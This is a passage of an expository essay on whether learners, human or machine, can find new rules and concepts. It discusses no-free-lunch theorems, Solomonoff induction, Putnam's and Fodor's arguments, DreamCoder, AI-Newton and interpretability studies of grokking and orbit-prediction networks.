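The weak point is the equal weighting of all eight completions, which assumes that the five bowls carry no information about the other three. Even after a million tasty bowls, the chance that the next new one is tasty would still be one half. The theorem is thus about a world in which nobody can learn anything, so all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert argued that we can't assume the real weights favour our preferred algorithm, since just as many possible weightings favour its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this makes the same assumption again, by treating all the weightings as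 equal. Wolpert wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms do equally well in practice.

A weaker theorem holds without the equal weighting. For any learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. The proof takes a labelling that the first learner gets wrong, and the second learner simply ignores the data and always outputs that labelling. The theorem rules out a universal learner, meaning one that succeeds wherever any learner could, but it doesn't rule out a learner that does very well in the world we live in.

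Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. A model here is a hypothesis space or a set of starting probabilities. In the falling-ball example, the same fitting procedure could work with rules of the form d = kt² or with a much larger set of curves. Mathematicians can often prove that, with enough data, such a procedure will do nearly as well as the best rule in its model, but they can't prove that the model is good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) says that the algorithm has a justification relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

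This also partly weakens Hume's problem. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of a logical slip. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A chemist can defend the assumptions behind a particular experiment without proving that nature is uniform everywhere. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit, that defence will rest on further assumptions, which a sceptic can also question. Scientists are in the same position and continue their research anyway.

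### Why simple rules work on real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one very general bias, a preference for simple rules, is useful across many problems. They are replying to the possible objection that, if every learner needs a bias, people have to supply the right one for each problem.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of flips. At most one string in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. Wolpert's equal weighting therefore puts almost all the weight on data without a pattern.

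The labels in real datasets can often be compressed. If a trained network predicts most of the labels, one can store the network and a list of corrections instead of all the labels. Goldblum and colleagues did this with several collections of images and tables, and the result was often much smaller than the full list of labels. This would almost never happen with random labels.

In other experiments, they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted new cases well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. The researchers also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to number sequences produced by formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence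 got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. Even GPT-2 models with random weights, which had seen no text, tended to produce repetitive sequences, so some of the bias towards simplicity must come from the design of the network, not from human writing.

A preference for short rules also comes with a guarantee. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a rule, and n the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than

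√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues apply a similar calculation to choosing a model. If a program picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, there is a 99% probability that that model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. They conclude that nobody should use the no-free-lunch theorems as an argument against automating machine learning or science.

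I think that conclusion is right, but the guarantees are narrower than they look.

These theorems assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data, so they apply when the learner is unsure of the rule but not when the rule changes. The bias toward simple rules helps only if rules that are simple in the learner's language are often true, which is Goodman's problem again. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out some short procedures. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, which loosens this limit without removing it.

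### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff took the preference for simple rules as far as it can go. His hypothesis space contains every program that prints 0s and 1s, and a program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). (No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) Whenever a program prints something that conflicts with the data, it drops out. The prediction comes from the programs that are left:

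probability that the next symbol is 1 = (weight of programs that print the data and then 1) / (weight of programs that print the data)

Suppose we write 1 for each green emerald. If "print 1 forever" takes 10 bits and "print 1 until 2030, then print 0" takes 25, the green rule starts with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the grue rule. Both rules predict 1 until 2030, so this ratio stays the same until then.

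Solomonoff proved that his method learns any rule that a computer can follow, including rules that only give probabilities. Let Sₙ be the expected squared difference between the method's probability and the true one at the nth prediction. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound as

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the length of the true rule in bits. For a 100-bit rule the right-hand side is about 35. This is the total for an endless series of predictions, so the errors have to shrink towards zero.

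It is easy to see why such a limit exists when the true rule involves no randomness. Suppose the method always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, and the true program's weight of 2^(−100) always remains, so there can be at most 100 wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors at around the complexity of the sequence.

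The theorem also covers rules that change, because "follow this rule until step 5,000, then that one" is itself a rule. If describing the change takes another 40 bits, the limit rises from 100 wrong guesses to 140. The method gets no warning of the change and may make many of its mistakes just after it, but it recovers using only past data and a fixed hypothesis space. So being limited to past data and a fixed hypothesis space does not in principle prevent a learner from finding new rules, at least where finding a rule means predicting correctly and not explaining.

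No computer can run the method exactly, because some programs go on forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate the predictions by running the programs for longer. However, *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that there is no way to tell how close the approximation is, and that a further step may make the prediction worse. If the computer stops at some fixed point, the method is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable rule.

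Sterkenburg also doubts that the method justifies a preference for simpler rules. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data accumulate, but that number can be arbitrarily large. In a language built around "grue", the grue rule could be the shorter one. Moreover, the guarantee of eventual success would hold for any weights, as long as every computable rule gets a nonzero one, though the weights determine which rules the method learns quickly.

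He also sees little use in describing neural networks as approximations to Solomonoff induction, because any computable predictor approximates it for some choice of language. It would be more useful to study which biases a given network has and which kinds of data they suit.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no method that runs on a computer can learn every computable rule. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought of such a logic as the design for a "learning machine".

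For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that follows a computable rule but that the predictor never learns. At each step, the next symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule at each step.

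For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next symbol is a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2).

| Sequence so far | Probability of 1 | Symbol written next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Laplace's rule fails on the sequence 0 1 0 1 0 1, which a child could continue. A predictor that looks for alternation would learn this sequence at once but would fail on a different one.

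This rules out a perfect learner, but an imperfect one could still learn many rules. For any finite list of computable rules, there is a computable predictor that learns all of them. The sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by a program made up of the predictor and a few lines of instructions. For a large language model, that program could include billions of weights. There is no obvious reason for natural data to follow such a rule, although an opponent with a copy of the model could follow it on purpose. Svozil and Svozil (2016), in *Induction and physical theory formation by Machine Learning*, similarly accept that computers cannot solve the general problem of induction, but still propose machine learning as a general way to form physical theories.

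Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot for several types of computable predictor. For each predictor of these types, there is another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in further cases too. This means there is always a better predictor, but it doesn't show that an AI system could find its own improved successor.

Putnam's argument also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate how they think. We could then write a sequence that a given person would never learn, although in practice nobody can run the copy of her brain that this would require. Changing her methods wouldn't help if she changed them in a computable way. The argument would also apply to a whole scientific community, which would count as one larger predictor. Sterkenburg thinks the prediction methods people can develop are plausibly computable, even if nature isn't.

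Someone who wants to exempt people from the theorems has to claim that human thought does something no computer can. The logician Kurt Gödel seems to have believed this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also leave open that scientific reasoning has informal elements that no algorithm captures, which would put it outside the no-free-lunch theorems. But being exempt from the theorems wouldn't guarantee that people succeed, and someone making this argument would still have to show that people find rules by these uncomputable means.

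*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) extends this work to learners that reason about scientific statements instead of strings of symbols. It covers ways of assigning probabilities to every statement in a language that includes arithmetic, as the language of science must. If all the truths of arithmetic get probability 1, then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, and so no computer can calculate them. Such a formula would pick out exactly the true statements of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula can do. A weaker system based on what is provable makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable. These results exclude an ideal reasoner with a probability for every statement, which working scientists have never been and a machine wouldn't need to be.

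### The causal hierarchy theorem

Predicting a sequence is different from knowing what would happen if someone interfered with it. Suppose a lamp and a fan are always both on or both off, and each state is equally common. The lamp's current might start the fan, or a hidden timer might run both.

| | The lamp starts the fan | A hidden timer runs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both on, with nobody interfering | 50% | 50% |
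| Both off, with nobody interfering | 50% | 50% |
| Fan on after someone turns on the lamp by hand | 100% | 50% |

A learner that only watches can't tell these two models apart, even after a billion observations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what we will see, what will happen if we intervene, and what would have happened if things had been different. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge at one level isn't enough to answer every question at the next level. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random would be an exception with probability zero.

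Even a perfect experiment can leave causal questions unanswered. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second. Neither people nor machines can tell from the trial's results which case is true.

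The theorem is a serious objection to a system that only observes, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can turn on the lamp itself. If the agent turns on the lamp and the fan stays off even once, the agent can rule out that the lamp starts the fan. If the agent turns on the lamp at ten unrelated moments and the fan is on each time, the probability of this under the timer model is only 1 in 1,024. A learner can also add assumptions to its observations. Astronomers can't move planets, but they can assume that gravity works in the sky as it does on Earth.

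Language models are a less obvious case. Pretraining gives them only text to predict, but much of that text reports interventions, from clinical trials to someone turning on a lamp and finding that the fan stayed off. A model that learns from these reports has more causal information than someone who has only watched the lamp and the fan. The theorem leaves open how well the model can answer causal questions that nobody has tested. For those, it would need sound assumptions or a way to run experiments.

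## Whether a learner can gain concepts it did not start with

A learner can use an experiment to decide which of two rules is true only if it can represent both. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor built on this point to argue that learning never gives anyone a fundamentally new concept. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), Rule and Piantadosi follow his argument through three versions and reply to it.

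### Fodor's argument

Suppose an experimenter shows a learner some objects, says which of them are "daxes", and asks for the rule. The learner has the concepts "small" and "red" and can join them with "and", "or" and "not". These concepts distinguish four kinds of object (small or not, red or not), so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them into daxes and other things. As the examples come in, the learner may drop "daxes are red" and settle on "daxes are small or red". But it could test the second hypothesis only because it could already state it. According to Fodor, the learner has learned what the word "dax" applies to but has not gained a concept. He called this belief fixation.

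Now suppose the daxes are the heavy objects, and the learner has no way to represent weight. More examples won't help, because evidence can only shift belief among the 16 rules and can't add a new one. To test the right hypothesis, the learner would first need the concept "heavy". Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than the language they already think in. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, where no program lets Python express something it couldn't express before.

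In 1981 Fodor went further and argued that most concepts are innate, including "carburetor". Philosophers and linguists had nearly always failed to define everyday words in simpler terms, so he inferred that most concepts have no parts from which people could assemble them. He added, "I am not convinced myself." Deigan (2021) points out in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* that Fodor's 2008 version no longer needed the claim about parts. Fodor now argued that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular", so people can't learn even compound concepts. He allowed that they might acquire concepts without learning them, for example through a brain process that experience sets off.

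Fodor's argument is the most exact form of the claim that induction can't make new rules. It depends only on the hypothesis space, so it covers every learner that selects from one, whatever steps the learner takes. Neumann and Larson instead rely on labels for kinds of inference, which are hard to apply to a real program. Thomas's objection to language models applies Fodor's argument to a network's weights. The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) defends this part of the argument as undeniable, on the grounds that induction can't begin until something has defined the hypothesis space.

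However, Fodor's argument was about people, so a critic who uses it to show that machines can't form new concepts must also accept that physicists can't.

### What a learner could express and what it has built

The psychologist Susan Carey offers the concept of number as a counterexample. On her account, children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of empty words. They also have simple mental pictures of small sets of objects. By matching the words to the sets, they work out that each next word means one more object, and extend this to numbers far beyond any set they can picture. Carey calls this bootstrapping.

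The philosopher Georges Rey replied that the children must have been able to express these numbers all along, or they could not have drawn the analogy. He granted that bootstrapping increases what a mind can actually use, but denied that it increases what a mind could in principle express. Carey answered that if "having" a concept only means being able to develop it one day, the claim that people have all their concepts at birth is empty, because everybody agrees with it.

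Deigan's reply to Fodor also depends on the difference between what a learner could express and what it can use. Some learning programs generate hypotheses at random. Such a program may find a good hypothesis and then take an extremely long time to find it again, unless it gives the hypothesis a label. Deigan argues that the program can't properly represent the idea without a label, because it has no other reliable way of getting back to it.

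Rule and Piantadosi measure this difference in bits. If it takes T bits to specify a concept, and the learner still has to get R of them from outside, then the learner possesses the concept to the degree T − R. They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. Each program has different buttons besides the keyboard.

| Buttons, none of them labelled | Bits the user must supply | Share already in the program |
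|---|---|---|
| None | 587,000 | 0% |
| One for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| One for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | 99.99% |
| One for the whole book | about 1 | nearly 100% |

(The chapter figure is the base-2 logarithm of 19!, the number of possible orders. For the sentences, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, which is the natural logarithm, and the table converts it to bits.)

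All four programs can express the same texts, so they are equal by Fodor's standard. But someone using only the keyboard has to supply the whole novel. On this view, a learner partly acquires the concept through any experience that reduces R. Belief fixation counts too, because a hypothesis the learner considers more probable takes fewer bits to pick out.

### Two symbols that can express every computable rule

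Computer scientists call a system universal if it can carry out every computation that any computer can. Some universal systems have very few basic parts, which bears on how much a learner has to start with. One of the smallest comes from combinatory logic. Wolfram (2021), in *Combinators and the Story of Computation*, says combinatory logic was introduced in 1920 and describes it as an extension of the discovery that a single operation, "nand", is enough for all of basic logic.

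Combinatory logic has two symbols, S and K. Writing f x means applying f to x, and each symbol has one rule for rewriting whatever follows it:

K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

K keeps the first of two things and drops the second. S gives z to both x and y, then applies one result to the other. Neither seems to have much to do with thought, but they can be combined into useful functions. One example is S (K S) K, which takes two functions f and g and performs one after the other:

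S (K S) K f g x
→ K S f (K f) g x
→ S (K f) g x
→ K f x (g x)
→ f (g x)

If g is "add one" and f is "double", this turns 3 into 8. The combination is called B. Another combination, S K K, is called I. It returns its input, because S K K x → K x (K x) → x.

These are enough to build the whole numbers, if we take a number n to mean "apply f to x, n times". Zero is K I, because K I f x → I x → x, which leaves x alone. To get from any number n to the next one, put S B in front of it:

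S B n f x → B f (n f) x → f (n f x)

S B n applies f one more time than n does. So one is S B (K I), two is S B (S B (K I)), and so on without end, although neither S nor K has anything to do with counting.

A recipe translates any formula containing a variable x into a function without variables. The variable x becomes S K K, and any part c that doesn't contain x becomes K c. Where one part P is applied to another part Q, the result is S P′ Q′, where P′ and Q′ are the translations of P and Q. The process is repeated for each remaining variable. S and K can also build a function that makes other functions call themselves, which provides repetition. Together, translation and repetition are enough to express every computable rule.

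This doesn't refute Fodor's claim about expressive power, since a universal system can never express more than it could at the start. But it removes the claim's strangest consequence, because a learner built on S and K can reach "carburetor" without having that concept stored at birth. The failure to define everyday words doesn't matter much either. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a text file is made of bits, not smaller text files, and a concept could likewise be made of computations simpler than any concept. *The computational origin of representation* (Piantadosi, 2020) develops this into a theory of the mind in which combinatory logic is an "assembly language" that networks of simple units could run.

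Rule and Piantadosi think that human minds are universal too, partly because people can use universal systems and reason about them. This assumes that the mind is a computation, which some philosophers deny. The point is easier to establish for machines, because a language model that can write and run programs can use them to express any computable rule, memory permitting, even though the format of its weights never changes. Thomas's fixed hypothesis space therefore limits what the network computes by itself, but not what it can find with a computer.

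But people and computers have limited memory, and Fodor set such limits aside as theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi consider this a mistake, because limited memory is what makes learning a real gain. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot express a concept that takes six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the concept with those two names. Its practical hypothesis space has grown, and it can repeat the process with the new names.

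### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built *DreamCoder*, a system that learns by writing programs and adding useful pieces of them to its own programming language. Each cycle has three phases.

In the waking phase, DreamCoder gets each task as a set of examples, such as [1, 2, 3] → [2, 4, 6], and searches for a short program that fits them. A neural network uses the examples to estimate how probable each program is, and DreamCoder tries the most probable ones first. It keeps up to five solutions per task.

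In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder searches for pieces that the solutions share. One early program doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number. Both contained a loop that went through the list, but the loops were mixed in with the rest of the code. DreamCoder rewrote the programs in about 10¹⁴ equivalent forms, which it stored compactly. In one of these forms, the shared part was separate from the rest, and it became a new function, which programmers call "map", that applies any given operation to each item of a list.

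DreamCoder adds a function to its library when this reduces the total

length of the library + length of all solutions rewritten with it

For instance, if a 12-symbol loop occurs in ten programs, it takes up 120 symbols in total. Defining it once and using a one-symbol name in each program takes 12 + 10 = 22 symbols.

In the dreaming phase, the system creates practice problems from random programs built with its current library. It trains the neural network on these problems and on the real tasks it has solved, so that the network gets better at predicting which functions a new task needs. Then the cycle starts again with the larger library.

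One of DreamCoder's 109 training tasks on lists of numbers was to sort a list, with only examples to learn from. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list. It used the filter to build a function that finds the largest number, then used that to build one that finds the nth largest. After six cycles it could sort a list by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. This program uses five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

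The reduction is so large because the number of programs to search grows roughly as (number of options at each step)^(number of steps). With ten options, 32 steps allow 10³² programs. A bigger library might raise the number of options to 30, but if it shortens the program to five steps, there are only about 24 million possibilities. Solomonoff's weighting is also exponential in program length, since each extra bit halves a program's weight.

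DreamCoder also worked on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, each given as numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and a few functions for handling lists. After eight cycles it had found 93% of the laws and identities, and had built vector addition, inner products and a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravitation and electric force. In text editing, it solved 3.7% of test problems within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

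People still supplied a lot, including the tasks, and a library is worthwhile only when tasks share hidden structure. When the researchers removed nearly all the list functions and left a minimal language from 1959, DreamCoder rebuilt the standard list functions from 20 simple exercises, but it needed about a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and recommended starting with more built in.

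Later systems have done that by adding language models. *VeriBase* (2026) describes several of them. LILO uses a language model to write programs and document the library, while LEGO-Prover and DreamProver collect proved mathematical lemmas for reuse. TheoryCoder-2, from *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), has a language model write abstract actions for the environments it explores, stating when each action applies and what it changes. The designers wrote these actions by hand for an earlier version, and for the new one they still had to supply a few toy examples unrelated to those environments, such as "eat", which turns something not eaten into something eaten. Without such examples, language models tend to produce abstractions that are too fine or too coarse.

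### AI-Newton and the invention of physical quantities

A library function is a composition, since one can always expand it into the starting language. Adding a physical quantity such as mass looks more like gaining a new concept. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds such quantities. The program had 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and its only measurements were positions, lengths and times, with some noise.

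AI-Newton defined velocity as the rate at which a ball's position changes. To define mass, it compared how far each ball stretched the same spring when hung from it. If one ball stretches the spring by two centimetres and another by four, the second has twice the mass. In other runs, it defined mass by how fast a ball on a spring oscillates. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The program found that the two agree and kept only one.

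AI-Newton then used the new quantities to find laws. It found that total kinetic energy stays the same in elastic collisions, and made this a candidate for a general law. The law failed when a ball was attached to a spring, so AI-Newton searched for a simple term that would correct it, and found the energy stored in the spring. Adding terms for gravity in the same way produced a law of conservation of energy that held in all the experiments. On average, AI-Newton found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

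Fang and colleagues say that the program had no prior physical knowledge, and the review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) repeats this. The designers did not give it the concepts of mass or energy, but they did tell it what forms a concept may take. One of these forms is a fixed property of an object that is measured in a standard experiment and then used in others. That is most of the idea behind mass, and the program only had to find out which experiment and which measurement to use. The designers also gave it the rule that a quantity that stays constant deserves a name. "Mass" was therefore in the hypothesis space from the beginning, as Fodor would say.

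Much remains to be done. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) presents a method that finds Kepler's third law in solar system data and combines it with other results to reach the law of gravitation. The paper acknowledges that the method works within Newton's concepts and that deeper ones, such as the nature of an interaction, are beyond its scope. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which some bodies move in ways that make sense only if each has a "charge" that no instrument detects. An agent gets credit for finding the charge's law only if it has passed the earlier steps, including inferring that the charge exists.

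*Unsatz* (2026) reports tests of four agents, based on GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, in 18 simulated worlds with hidden quantities. The agents succeeded in 8 of 72 attempts, and in only 17 of 72 when they could see every hidden quantity. They often worked out which variables a model needed and which ones affected each other, then got the equations wrong. If adding concepts were the main obstacle, showing the agents the missing quantities should have helped much more.

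### The cost of search

Fodor was right that whatever a learner comes to think must have been possible for it from the start. If human minds are computations, this applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't explain why people could invent physics and machines couldn't. The text of *The Hobbit* was likewise possible as soon as there was an alphabet, but Tolkien still had to write it. Learners differ in how much they have to search before they reach a useful concept, and in how well they recognise it.

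A library helps most with concepts that resemble earlier ones. DreamCoder adds to its library the abstractions that would have shortened its past solutions, but the next problem may need different ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners who have to form abstractions one at a time, without knowing which tasks are coming. It discusses earlier work that found that DreamCoder-style compression explains only part of how people reuse abstractions.

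Existing concepts can even make a new one harder to learn. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people's intuitive ideas of space and time may make relativity harder to learn, so that learning it takes more information than specifying it (in their terms, R is greater than T). A program whose library comes entirely from Newtonian problems could have the same difficulty. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a revolution in physics would require AI systems to build new theoretical frameworks and keep risky hypotheses long enough to test them. Neither DreamCoder nor AI-Newton has changed a framework in this way, so their results give no estimate of how much search it would take.

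## Networks trained from scratch where the true law is known

DreamCoder and AI-Newton look for reusable concepts because they were designed to. Most neural networks only learn to predict. Some researchers, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, have argued that this is enough for a network to discover laws, because it can predict its data really well only if it has found the law that produced them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this hope to the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable, and Isaac Newton later found the laws that explain the ellipses.

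The claim is hard to test on a chatbot because its training data already include Newton's laws. Researchers can instead choose a law, train a network from scratch on data that follow it, and look for the law in the trained network.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 150 − 113 = 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 51 comes after 50. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

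The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The procedure has four steps.

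1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these to get the angle of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 when c is right.
4. Repeat for several values of k, add up the results, and pick the c with the highest total.

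Going past a full turn of the circle subtracts 113 automatically. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the results for three possible answers to 100 + 50, if every k counts equally.

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
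| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 45 would score almost as high as 37. The other values of k rule it out.

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. The formula in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies (the values of k), the network did no better than chance, but when they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than with nothing removed.

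However, the network could already predict its training data perfectly by memorising it, so good prediction alone didn't force it to find this procedure. Grokking occurred only with a further pressure, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training and so favours solutions that need only small ones. This inductive bias removed the memorised answers after the general procedure had formed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account for an even simpler network. It also proves, for a simplified version, that the frequencies compete within each unit of the network, and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

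Later work has found circles like these in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) replaced the usual learning rule with several others, and the networks that grokked still used the clock procedure. Some networks instead learn a variant that researchers call "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how training settings affect which version a network learns, but argues that all of them share one abstract algorithm.

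*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition. The method is easier to see modulo 7, where the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. An earlier study of networks trained on such tasks reported that they used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. The pattern appears only when the numbers are ordered by exponent, so researchers can miss a rule in a network by looking for it in the wrong form.

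These networks formed rules that nobody programmed into them. Because the symbols were arbitrary, a network couldn't answer an unseen sum by copying a similar one. But the rule never changed, and every number appeared in training. A network whose 113 symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 112 has no input for the number 113, so it can't adapt to a clock with 114 hours.

### Stating a rule after seeing only examples

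The addition network can't describe its own procedure, so people had to extract it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can put into words a rule it has seen only in use. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small new dataset, rather than training a model from scratch.

The dataset covered 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names. Each example gave one input and one output, such as 19 and 6 for the function that divides by three and rounds down, and no example defined a function. When later asked what a function computes, the model could often write the definition as a line of code. It could also work backwards from an output to the input.

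In another test, the model saw only the distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. It did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that it had worked out the hidden fact during training.

GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. GPT-4 did better on the tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old. A more lasting limit is that the pretraining data already contained a lot of code that divides by three and many facts about Paris. The model used induction to infer which familiar rule fitted scattered evidence, but it didn't need a new concept to do so.

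### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested the claim on planetary orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

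Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by looking at what it learns easily. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next. A network that already represents these quantities should need only a few examples to learn any simple function of them. The researchers made 100 small datasets from such functions, fine-tuned a copy of the network on each, and examined the copies' answers for new cases, a method they call an inductive bias probe. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for very similar ones.

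They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions, a method called symbolic regression. It ran five times on different samples of solar systems and found five different formulas. With m₁ and m₂ for the two masses and r for the distance, two of them and the true law are:

- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
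- F ∝ m₁m₂/r² (Newton)

The first of these doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the fine-tuning data contained enough information to find it.

The network couldn't have learned the planets' masses from their orbits. If M is the mass of the sun and m that of a planet, then ma = GMm/r², so a = GM/r² and the planet's mass cancels out. The missing information probably explains some of the poor result on the general probe. But for the force test, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two known forces from each test orbit, so it mainly had to know how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the recorded motion, and its formula was still wrong: F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

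The researchers found a likely reason in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. To predict the next move, the networks had needed only enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal.

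Othello also gives some evidence on the other side. After fine-tuning, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. Learning to predict moves had given it useful but incomplete information about the board.

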